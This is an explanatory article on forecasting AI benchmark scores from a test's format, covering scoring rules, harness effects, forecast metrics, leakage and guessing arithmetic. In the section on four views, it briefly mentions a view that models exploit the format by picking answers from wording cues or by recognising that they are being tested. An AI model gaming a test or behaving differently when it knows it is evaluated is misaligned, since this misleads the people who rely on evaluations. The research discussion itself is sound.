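# Predicting Benchmark Results from the Test Format

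## What a test format is and what can be forecast from it

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's designers know its format before anyone runs a model on it, including how many answer options each question will have, how answers will earn points, how many steps a task takes, and which tools the model may use. Predicting benchmark results from the test format means estimating a model's score from these details before anyone runs the model on the test.

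Suppose a team plans a test of veterinary knowledge for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It has decided on 500 questions with four answer options each but hasn't written any of them. Vets who can write good questions charge for their time, so the team first wants to know whether a current model will get about 50% or about 80% of the questions right. A score of 80% would leave later models much less room to improve than a score of 50%, and the team might then do better to spend its money on a different design.

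### The parts of the planned test

Each of the 500 questions is an item. In tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, an item may instead be a bug to fix or a flight to book. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarking to psychological testing, with the model as the test taker and the score as a measurement from which people draw conclusions.

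The scoring rule turns answers into that score. The team gives one point per correct choice and divides the total by 500. If the questions fall into subjects of unequal size, the team must also decide whether to average over all the questions at once, or within each subject first and then across subjects. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, that choice changes the score by several percentage points, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper also explains why so many tests offer options. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are the models under test. Multiple choice avoids the problem because a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key.

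The test format is everything about a benchmark except the content of its items. The veterinary test has 500 items, four options per item, one point each, no tools, and a single step from question to answer. A test of medieval history could have the same format. Real formats are sometimes less uniform. Biderman and colleagues point out that ARC, a set of science questions with four options, contains exactly one question with five.

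A description outlines the subject as well as the format. It covers the task, the source of the data, the format and the setup, but includes no items or results. The team's description might read: "Vets adapt four-option questions on diagnosis in farm animals from the case notes of their own practices. Answers are scored by accuracy, and the prompt contains no worked examples." Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) study forecasts from such descriptions in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They also remove the names of the datasets, which makes it harder for a forecaster to recall a published score instead of predicting one.

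The last component is the harness, the software that presents the items to the model, gives it any tools and collects its answers. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from an agent harness, which lets the model act. Here, "harness" covers both. The field still uses these terms loosely. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked readers of its announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* which terms the field should standardise.

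The harness matters to a forecaster because it can change a model's score even when the items and the number of options stay the same. Biderman and colleagues ran several older models on the harder part of ARC with two common styles of prompt. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first style and 72.4% with the second. Falcon-7B did better with the first, scoring 40.2% compared with 25.9% with the second. The team therefore needs to specify the harness in its question.

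### How much the forecaster knows

Forecasters can start from very different amounts of information, and it helps to lay these out as a ladder.

| What the forecaster has | In the veterinary case | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The format only | 500 items, four options, one point each, no tools | Forecast from the format |
| The description | The format plus subject, source of the questions and setup | Forecast from the format |
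| The items | The 500 finished questions | Comparison |
| A few results | The model's answers to, say, 30 of the questions | Comparison |
| Results on other benchmarks | The model's scores on existing medical and science tests | Comparison |

The format includes only what the team can have at the planning stage. Items don't exist until the vets have written them, and there are no results until someone has run a model on the test, so a forecast that needs either comes too late to help decide whether to build the test. Counting the description as part of the format is a judgement call, and a purist would count only what is on the index card. But a team nearly always has a description before it has questions, and a forecaster who doesn't know the subject cannot tell a test of cattle diagnosis from a test of primary-school spelling.

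What the items add, above all, is difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a benchmark score in a way that makes the gap easy to see. Give each item a difficulty *z* between 0 and 1, and let *s(z)* be the model's expected score on an item of that difficulty. The score on a test of *n* items is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

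The format gives the number of questions, *n*, but not their difficulty. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy veterinary questions and 40% of hard ones. If the vets write 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the model gets 360 + 40 = 400 right, which is 80%. If they write 100 easy and 400 hard, it gets 90 + 160 = 250 right, which is 50%. The team was trying to choose between these two scores, and the same model could get either one on a test that matches the index card.

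Anyone who forecasts from the format must therefore assume something about difficulty, even if they don't state it. This makes the other rungs useful for comparison. If a forecaster who reads all 500 questions does barely better than one who saw only the description, the description already held most of the useful information. A large difference between them measures what the format leaves out.

Results on other benchmarks don't quite fit as the top rung, because they are evidence about the model and hardly at all about the new questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from the scores already there. It includes only benchmarks with scores for at least eight of the models, so its method can't be applied to a test that hasn't been written yet. Every lower rung also includes some knowledge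 of the model's other results, because a forecaster who knows the model's name has usually heard how well it does elsewhere, and it would be odd to forecast a score for a model one knew nothing about.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan similarly suggests giving forecasters only a high-level description, only some of the test items, or fewer earlier results. Chan's forecasters always start with some results from the model in question, which puts them above the line in the table, but the reasoning also applies below it. When forecasters can look up less, a good forecast depends more on understanding.

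### What there is to forecast

To choose between 50 and 80, the team needs to forecast an absolute score, but the 500 questions do not exist yet. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the larger population of similar questions. Before the vets start writing, the team can only forecast generalized accuracy. The particular 500 questions they write will then move the score by around two points either way (one standard error, treating each question as an independent draw), a small amount compared with the 30-point gap.

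A team choosing between a test about farm animals and one about pets, or between four answer options and ten, often only needs to know which test would be harder. A forecaster can get this right even when the predicted scores are inaccurate. For example, if the forecasts for two tests are 60 and 70 and the actual scores are 45 and 52, the forecasts are off by 15 and 18 points but still put the tests in the right order. Park and colleagues grade absolute scores and orderings separately.

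A narrower problem is predicting which items are hard, which examiners had to do long before there were language models. Examiners use an item's difficulty to decide whether it enters an exam and to compare scores between versions of the exam, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) notes, and they need to know it before they can use a new question. They usually measure it by field testing, in which they add new questions to a live exam, leave them out of the candidates' marks and count how many people get each one right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no candidates because it predicts difficulty from the question's text. The test format cannot rank the 500 veterinary questions by difficulty, because they all share one format. It could help only in a test whose items differ in format, such as one that mixes two-step and ten-step tasks.

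Forecasting how long a test will stay hard requires predicting how well models that nobody has built yet will do on it. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1998, was used for some years to test new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it and describe it as essentially solved. Scores rose faster on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software. Anthropic reports an increase from 40% to more than 80% within a year. For the veterinary test, the forecast might be a date for saturation, when the test no longer separates the best models. A team could forecast the first score almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about that date.

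### Why anyone would want such a forecast

The plainest reason to forecast results is cost. Park and colleagues say researchers may pay for writing, annotation and computing before they know whether a test will be too easy, too hard or unsuitable for distinguishing between models. Running tests is also expensive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release report for the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in the one for Kimi K2.5, and developers will have run many of the same tests repeatedly during training. They say such evaluations can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. A 500-question multiple-choice test is relatively cheap to run, so most of the veterinary team's money goes to writing the questions.

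A team with several possible designs can also use forecasts to decide which to build. Park and colleagues compare this with virtual screening in drug discovery, where software scores candidate molecules and chemists then test the promising ones in the laboratory. The software only has to be good enough to improve the order in which people try things, not to replace the experiment.

A written forecast also helps a team notice surprising results. If the forecast was 65 and the model scores 20, which is below what guessing would earn, the first things to check are the answer key and the harness. Anthropic gives similar advice about agent tests: when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model. Chan uses surprise to check the forecaster. A developer that cannot predict how its model will do on further tests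 probably cannot predict how the model will behave with users either, and a regulator might reasonably ask that developer for more testing.

Chan is unsure that predicting results is always worthwhile, since someone with doubts about a model could run a wider range of tests instead. That works only if the tests already exist, so the objection is weaker for a team still deciding what to write. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that at every level of forecast, a predicted score lacks information that running the benchmark can provide, such as where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions before.

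### Four views

Researchers disagree about how much of a benchmark score can be forecast from the test format. Some think much of it can be calculated, because guessing sets a floor, faulty questions set a ceiling, and errors compound over the steps of a long task. Others think an expert or a language model can make a rough but useful estimate from a written description of the test. More sceptical researchers think difficulty lies in the questions themselves, so a forecaster has to see those or, better still, a few results. Still others argue that models exploit the format, for example by picking the right option from cues in the wording of the choices or by recognising that they are taking a test. They say the calculation then fails because the format has changed the behaviour it was meant to predict.

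## How a forecast is tested against the result

Suppose the veterinary team plans five tests instead of one. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, write down the score they expect a particular model to get on each. The team then builds the tests and runs the model on them.

| Test | Actual score | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animals | 45 | 65 | 52 |
| Horses | 52 | 70 | 48 |
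| Exotic pets | 60 | 78 | 66 |
| Cats and dogs | 71 | 90 | 64 |
| Basic anatomy | 82 | 97 | 75 |

Whether Ana or Ben is the better forecaster depends on what the team wanted to know.

### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between forecast and actual scores. Ana misses by 20, 18, 18, 19 and 15 points, an average of 18. Ben misses by 7, 4, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 6.2.

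Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of tests that a forecaster puts in the right order. Five tests make ten pairs, and Ana gets all ten right. Ben gets eight, because he expected the horse test to be harder than the farm animal test, and the cat and dog test to be harder than the exotic pet test. Ana's numbers are off by almost three times as much as Ben's, but she is the better guide for a team that only wants to know which test will be hardest.

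Correlation also ignores the size of the miss. The usual version, Pearson's *r*, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and scores follow a straight line. Ana gets 0.996 and Ben 0.90. Rank correlation does the same with ranks instead of values, and gives Ana 1 and Ben 0.8. Ana is too optimistic by about the same amount every time, so subtracting 18 from each of her forecasts reduces her mean absolute error to 1.2. The team can't know the 18 in advance, but could estimate it roughly from one or two results.

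One weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it counts a pair of tests one point apart as much as a pair 40 points apart. Park and colleagues therefore also report it for pairs whose actual scores differ by at least a set amount. This helps explain a forecaster's mistakes, but it can't help anyone choose which forecasts to trust, because the gap between scores is known only after the tests have run. They also compare only pairs that share a dataset, metric and prompting method, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that one metric tends to give higher numbers than another.

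All these measures penalise overestimates and underestimates equally. Chan points out that underestimating a model's dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it. But a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything.

For single items, forecasters usually give a probability instead of a score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the model answers correctly and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens. If the model has a true probability *q* of answering correctly and the forecaster says *p*, the expected cost is

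$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly *q*, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), remains even when the forecast equals *q*.

A perfect forecast of the total score can look mediocre, or worthless, when someone grades it question by question. A forecaster who knows only the format has to give all 500 veterinary questions the same probability. Suppose the forecaster says 50% and the model gets exactly half of them right. The mean absolute error is zero, but the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% out of ignorance. If the forecast and the model's score are both 80%, the Brier score is 0.16.

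In business forecasting, a method's rank can depend on whether it is scored on totals or on individual items. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared 19 methods of predicting monthly sales on a marketplace for technicians. The company's own method ranked second at forecasting total sales but 17th at forecasting sales for individual customers over the same periods. Customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total, which moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Ups and downs on individual benchmark questions probably cancel out in much the same way, so anyone comparing two forecasters should check that both were predicting totals or both were predicting items.

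### What a forecast has to beat

Ben's error of 6.2 points means little without a baseline to compare it with. Random guesses between 0 and 100 are too easy to beat, because anyone who follows the field knows roughly what scores models get. The usual baseline is the average score of all the benchmarks in the set, which is 62 in the table. Someone who predicted 62 for all five benchmarks would miss by 17, 10, 2, 9 and 20 points, a mean absolute error of 11.6. Ben beats this and Ana doesn't, although the baseline doesn't rank the tests at all.

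On the benchmark results that Park and colleagues collected, this baseline had an error of 21.4 points for papers from 2023 and 2024 and 23.0 points for papers from 2025. A forecaster who is off by 20 points on that collection has therefore learned very little from the descriptions. The same error would be very poor on a set of tests where every score lies between 70 and 80, because predicting the average there can't be off by more than 10 points. Comparing how far forecasters improve on the baseline makes more sense than comparing raw errors from different studies.

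Park and colleagues calculate the average from the actual scores, which gives this baseline an advantage because no forecaster has those scores beforehand. However, the median would be at least as hard to beat on absolute error. In the veterinary table, using it would lower the baseline's error from 11.6 to 11.2.

Park and colleagues also try a baseline that averages the scores of benchmarks with similar descriptions. Its errors were 19.9 and 21.2 points for the two periods, only slightly better than using the overall average, so similarity between descriptions, at least as their software measures it, helps little with forecasting.

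For human forecasters, Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If a developer's own staff predict no better than this group, their inside knowledge isn't helping them. Chan also warns against setting the passing standard so high, or restricting information so tightly, that nobody could pass even with a well-understood model.

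### Keeping the answer away from the forecaster

Leakage occurs when information about the result reaches the forecaster before the forecast. A forecaster that already knows the result can beat every baseline. Leakage is a particular concern when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may have included the published score, and it may be reproducing that score instead of predicting it.

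The easiest defence is to edit the description. Park and colleagues remove dataset names, numerical results and summary statistics. In a human check of 60 descriptions, none gave away a score and 59 hid the dataset's name. But a model trained on many texts about a well-known test may still recognise it from the task alone. Editing also removes some details a forecaster could fairly use, and the checkers rated the descriptions 3.94 out of 5 for keeping relevant detail. Finally, the descriptions come from papers written after the results were known, so some hindsight may survive in the wording, and they are more specific than a real team's plan would be.

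Web search can undo the editing. When Park and colleagues tried the search built into GPT-5, the OpenAI model making the forecasts, roughly 70% of the source papers became identifiable. So they switched to a search tool that excludes those papers.

A stronger defence is to use only results newer than the forecaster's training data, as Park and colleagues do with 1,523 results from 2025. But 974 of these came from running a model on a dataset from an earlier paper, so the forecaster might have read about other scores on that dataset. GPT-5's mean absolute error was 14.7 points on these results and 15.1 on the 549 from newly introduced datasets. The small gap suggests that any knowledge of earlier scores didn't help much, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

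Forecasting new papers as soon as they appear leaves even less time for leakage. Park and colleagues collected 79 results from 52 papers that search engines had not yet indexed. They let GPT-5 search the web but discarded any forecast if the search had found the paper. The error was 14.1 points with search and 15.0 without, compared with 25.5 when the average score was used as the forecast. Memory of the published results can't easily explain GPT-5's lower error. Still, 79 results is a small sample, and the papers were already public when GPT-5 made its forecasts. The check could also have missed copies or summaries of a paper, and Park and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out indirect leakage.

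Organisers can instead keep the test benchmarks private and ask forecasters to submit a program that runs on the organisers' computers, so the forecasters never see the questions or the results. This works less well if a benchmark is already public under its own name, because a language model inside the program may have read about it. A team that submits many times can also learn something about the hidden tests by adjusting its program in response to the scores. Keeping the benchmarks private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test data.

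### Fixing the harness and the scoring rule

Even with no leakage, a forecast needs a single result to compare it with, but one model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

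With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
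|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

"GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could refer to any of twelve official scores between 17.5% and 99.9%. A forecast of 65% would be off by 2 points against one of them and by 35 against another. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and hardly any on the other. The direction of its effect is also hard to guess, since the model scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

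OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also began dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later saw with GPT-6 Astra.

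Each harness suits a different purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now reports scores from both. A forecaster has to specify both the harness and the level of effort.

The forecast and the result must also use the same scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so solving a game in many actions earns less than solving it in few. A forecaster who expected the score to be a count of solved games would be predicting a different score, even if they assumed the right harness.

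### Writing the forecast down first

Preregistration means writing down a prediction and its pass mark before collecting the data. For the veterinary test, the team might file this note: "With harness version 2, high reasoning effort and no tools, the model will score 65% on the 500 questions, counting a missing answer as wrong. The forecast passes if it is closer to the result than the model's average score on existing medical tests is." The note would also name the exact model version.

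Preregistering the forecast prevents the team from switching to a more favourable harness after seeing the results, or deciding then that only the ordering mattered. It doesn't prevent leakage, because a forecaster can register a result they have already seen. It also doesn't stop someone from registering twenty forecasts and publicising the best one, unless readers can see all twenty. In Chan's scheme, an administrator also has to stop the forecaster from secretly running the test beforehand, perhaps by limiting their access to the model or computing power.

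The note should also say what would count as evidence about the format itself. A design change's effect on the forecast is separate from its effect on the model's score, a distinction Park and colleagues also make. They took 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of options, to 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20. In all 50 cases the predicted score tended to fall as the options increased, with a median rank correlation of -0.87 and an average drop of 15.6 points. The number of options therefore affected the forecasts, but nobody ran the target models on the altered tasks, so the experiment can't show whether their actual scores would have fallen, or by how much.

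To test the forecast, the veterinary team would have to write one set of questions, make a four-option and a ten-option version of each, and run the same model on both versions in the same harness. Suppose the forecast was a drop from 80% to 70%, and the score fell from 80% to 78%. The forecaster would have predicted the right direction but a drop five times too large. That error could matter a great deal to a team about to pay vets to write six extra wrong answers per question.

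### The NeurIPS 2026 competition

The largest public test of such forecasts is a competition run by AIMS, a Stanford University lab that studies AI measurement. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as one of 16 competitions this year. Under the rules in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each team submits a program that estimates the probability that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, without running the system on that question.

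The rules define an AI system as a model together with its harness, the harness version and the reasoning effort, which avoids the ambiguity over ARC-AGI-3. The same model in two harnesses counts as two systems. For each prediction, the program receives the names of the model and its provider, the harness and its version, and the reasoning effort. It also receives the text of the question, any tools involved and an anonymous code for the benchmark.

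AIMS randomly assigned candidate benchmarks to a public training pool and a private test pool. Teams can train on the public pool, which AIMS releases through its *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of 92.1 million recorded responses from 781 AI systems. A submitted program should not have seen the private benchmarks before. During scoring, the program can contact approved services that run AI models, but it can't search the web. After each submission, teams get feedback on a fresh sample of hidden data. At the end, AIMS compares all teams on a common sample.

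The program predicts each system's results on each benchmark six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of that system's actual results. To keep these separate from the results it has to predict, AIMS takes system–benchmark pairs with at least 80 questions and splits the questions in half at random. The program can see results only from one half and is scored only on the other. Teams may also write a rule for choosing which results to see. The questions come up one at a time, and the program can't go back to one the rule skipped. A team without a rule gets a random selection.

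AIMS calculates a Brier score at each of the six stages and combines them into one number, the area under the learning curve. Writing $B_n$ for the Brier score after *n* revealed results, the formula is

$$\text{Brier ALC} = \frac{B_0 + 2\,(B_1 + B_3 + B_7 + B_{15}) + B_{31}}{10}$$

The weights come from plotting the six scores. Adding one to each budget gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so straight lines between neighbouring points make five strips of equal width. The first and last scores get half the weight of the four middle scores because each forms a side of one strip instead of two.

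AIMS illustrates this with a program whose Brier scores are 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. The first and last scores add up to 0.31, and the middle four, which count twice, add up to 0.545. The weighted average is therefore (0.31 + 2 × 0.545) / 10 = 0.140. Lower is better, and a program that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. AIMS calculates this average for each system–benchmark pair and then averages the pairs equally, so a benchmark with thousands of questions counts no more than one with a hundred.

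A 1 in the data doesn't always mean the system did well. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same budgets and formula, notes that in some tasks a 1 means a successful attack. On those tasks, a program that predicts more 1s for stronger systems could be systematically wrong until it is given a few results.

$B_0$, the score before the program has seen any results, is the part of the competition relevant to forecasts from the format. But the program can already read every question at that stage, so it has more information than a team that has only a plan. $B_0$ also has little influence on the final ranking. If the program in the example improved its first score from 0.22 to 0.12, a large gain, its total would fall only from 0.140 to 0.130. Although the rules don't require it, a team could better estimate the value of the format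 by running its program a second time with the question text blanked out and comparing the two values of $B_0$.

AIMS has not posted any results on the competition's page. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives 20 November 2026 as the deadline for code, and NeurIPS lists 11 and 12 December for workshops and competitions in Sydney. For an earlier edition, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) said winners would be named in September, but neither that announcement nor the programme for the October workshop, in AIMS's *AI Measurement Science*, names any.

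## The view that much of a score can be calculated from the format

Some features of a score follow from arithmetic, whichever model takes the test. A blind guesser has a one-in-four chance on a four-option question, and a wrong answer key lowers even a perfect solver's score. A forecast built from facts like these requires no model runs, and it can't suffer from leakage because it uses no results. Anyone who disagrees with it can point to the assumption they reject, which is harder to do with an expert's hunch.

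### Guessing

Suppose the model in the veterinary case can answer a share *g* of the questions unaided, meaning without any help from the options, and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options it gets all of the first group right and 1/*k* of the second, so

$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{k} = \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)g$$

The first term on the right, 1/*k*, is the chance floor. If *g* is 0.6, the expected score is 80% with two options, 70% with four and 64% with ten. Adding more options could lower it by at most 4 more points, because the expected score never drops below *g*.

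The formula can help the team decide whether to use four options or ten. Going from four to ten lowers the expected score by 0.15(1 − *g*), which is 6 points if *g* is 0.6 and only 1.5 points if *g* is 0.9. The vets would have to write 3,000 extra wrong answers, so the change isn't worth the work if the team expects a strong model.

Examiners use the same reasoning in reverse to estimate *g* from a score. A blind guesser gets one lucky answer for every *k* − 1 wrong ones, so the classical correction for guessing subtracts *W*/(*k* − 1) from the number of right answers, where *W* is the number of wrong ones. If the model gets 350 of the 500 questions right, the correction subtracts 150/3 = 50 and leaves 300, or 60%. The Dutch progress test, which roughly 10,000 medical students take four times a year, applies this correction to questions with two to five options. According to *Comparison of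 formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, the penalty for a wrong answer is a full point with two options and a quarter of a point with five. Those students can choose "I don't know" instead, but if models have to answer every question, the correction only rescales their scores and doesn't change their ranking.

Both calculations assume that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible", and *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reports that critics have objected to it since the correction appeared in 1920. Test takers often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question it can't answer will get half of those right, so with *g* at 0.6 it scores 80% instead of 70%. The correction would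 then put *g* at 0.73. The main dispute with those who think models exploit the format is over how much models gain by ruling out options.

A model can also score below the floor of 1/*k*, because a well-written wrong answer may attract a model that knows a little. Some harnesses, though, give chance-level scores even to models that don't produce usable answers. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. When its software can't find an answer in a model's output, it picks an option at random, so a model that produced gibberish would still get about a tenth of the questions right.

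### Steps and attempts

Suppose the team also plans an agent test, in which a model manages a clinic's appointment book and each task takes 20 steps. The model earns a point only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and success at one step makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply. The chance of completing *n* steps is

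$$p^n$$

With *p* at 0.95 and 20 steps per task, a model would complete about 36% of the tasks. It would complete 12% if *p* were 0.90 and 82% if *p* were 0.99, so small differences in *p* produce large differences in the score.

An all-or-nothing rule also lowers the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random will get all of five four-option questions right about once in a thousand tries. One existing method counts an item as correct only if the model picks the right option under every rotation of the four options, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 1/4 to 1/256.

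In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) grouped questions from existing tests, mostly by shared passage, video or topic, and reported how often the best model got a whole group right. Their results can be used to check the multiplication. The forecast column below is *pⁿ*, calculated from the share of single questions that the top-scoring model answered correctly.

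| Test | Questions per group | Single questions right | Forecast for whole group | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading) | 4 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| QuALITY (long passages) | 5 | 95.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 3 | 89.8% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| GPQA (expert science) | 5 | 88.7% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| Video-MME (video) | 3 | 69.0% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 3 | 51.3% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
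| MedXpertQA-MM (medical images) | 3 | 42.9% | 7.9% | 6.3% |

Every forecast is within 3 points of the result, which is impressive for a formula with one input. But these tests consist of separate multiple-choice questions, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. In the appointment book task, a booking under the wrong date at step 3 may make every later step wrong.

The 36% figure assumes that steps fail independently. Without that assumption, a success rate of 95% per step is compatible with any score from zero to 95% on 20-step tasks. If all the failures fall on the same 5% of tasks, the score is 95%. A 5% failure rate over 20 steps averages one failure per task, so if no task contains more than one, every task fails and the score is zero.

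Some departures from independence have a predictable direction. Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which makes *pⁿ* too low. Suppose the model gets every step right on half of the tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average per step is still 95%, but it completes about 56% of the tasks. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If the model repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and it completes about 60% of the tasks.

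Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a related result for text that a model writes piece by piece. When each piece depends only on its near neighbours, as in structured output such as code, the accumulated error stays under a limit. When distant pieces depend on each other, the error can't fall below a certain level. A checker that occasionally corrects the text reduces the error. The theory is about written output and shouldn't be used to calculate a number for the appointment book, but it suggests that how tightly the steps are linked is a better guide than how many there are.

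Some benchmarks give a model several attempts at a task and award the point if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *m* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

By the formula, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 83% with five attempts, but this is too high when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is again 30%, but five attempts raise it only to about 49%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts gain nothing. A model that misreads a task will often misread it the same way each time, so on most real tests more attempts probably help less than the formula implies.

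### Why progress can look sudden

The all-or-nothing rule also affects how progress looks from one model to the next. If five successive models get 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of steps right, they score 1%, 4%, 12%, 36% and 100% on 20-step tasks. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the last two models were breakthroughs, although per-step accuracy rose by the same 5 points each time.

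*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of a score can be calculated from the format. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were missing in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones, at a size nobody could predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed the jumps to the choice of metric. In the GPT-3 family, performance on long answers rose sharply when the whole answer had to be right, but smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct the model's answer. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more of the digits right on addition problems.

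Any pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model's hidden score as changing gradually with size, while the benchmark measures only the chance that this score exceeds a threshold. That chance can rise sharply as the hidden score slowly passes the threshold.

Later researchers accept the mechanism but doubt that it explains every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy stayed flat until the models' error at predicting their training text fell below a certain level, then rose. Two measures without a pass mark, including the Brier score, began to improve at the same point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting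 values. On an addition task, the runs' results fell into distinct clusters, even under a continuous measure of error.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo decided which results counted as jumps. Their threshold seems too strict, since four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric accounts for some reported jumps and not others, which seems right. An all-or-nothing format gives a forecaster good reason to expect scores to stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. The forecaster can't tell from the format when the climb will happen, because that depends on *p*.

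In ordinary multiple choice, a larger model can score lower on a question than a smaller one even when it gives the right answer a higher probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and many harnesses treat the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. For example, if a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 2% and one wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, the smaller model scores 1 on the question and the larger model scores 0.

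In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) checked, question by question, whether the results of five families of models improved with the computing power used in training. On the harder part of ARC, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they scored the model's choice as right or wrong. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the correlation. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, but the scoring method weakens the correlation, so the same problem probably affects larger models.

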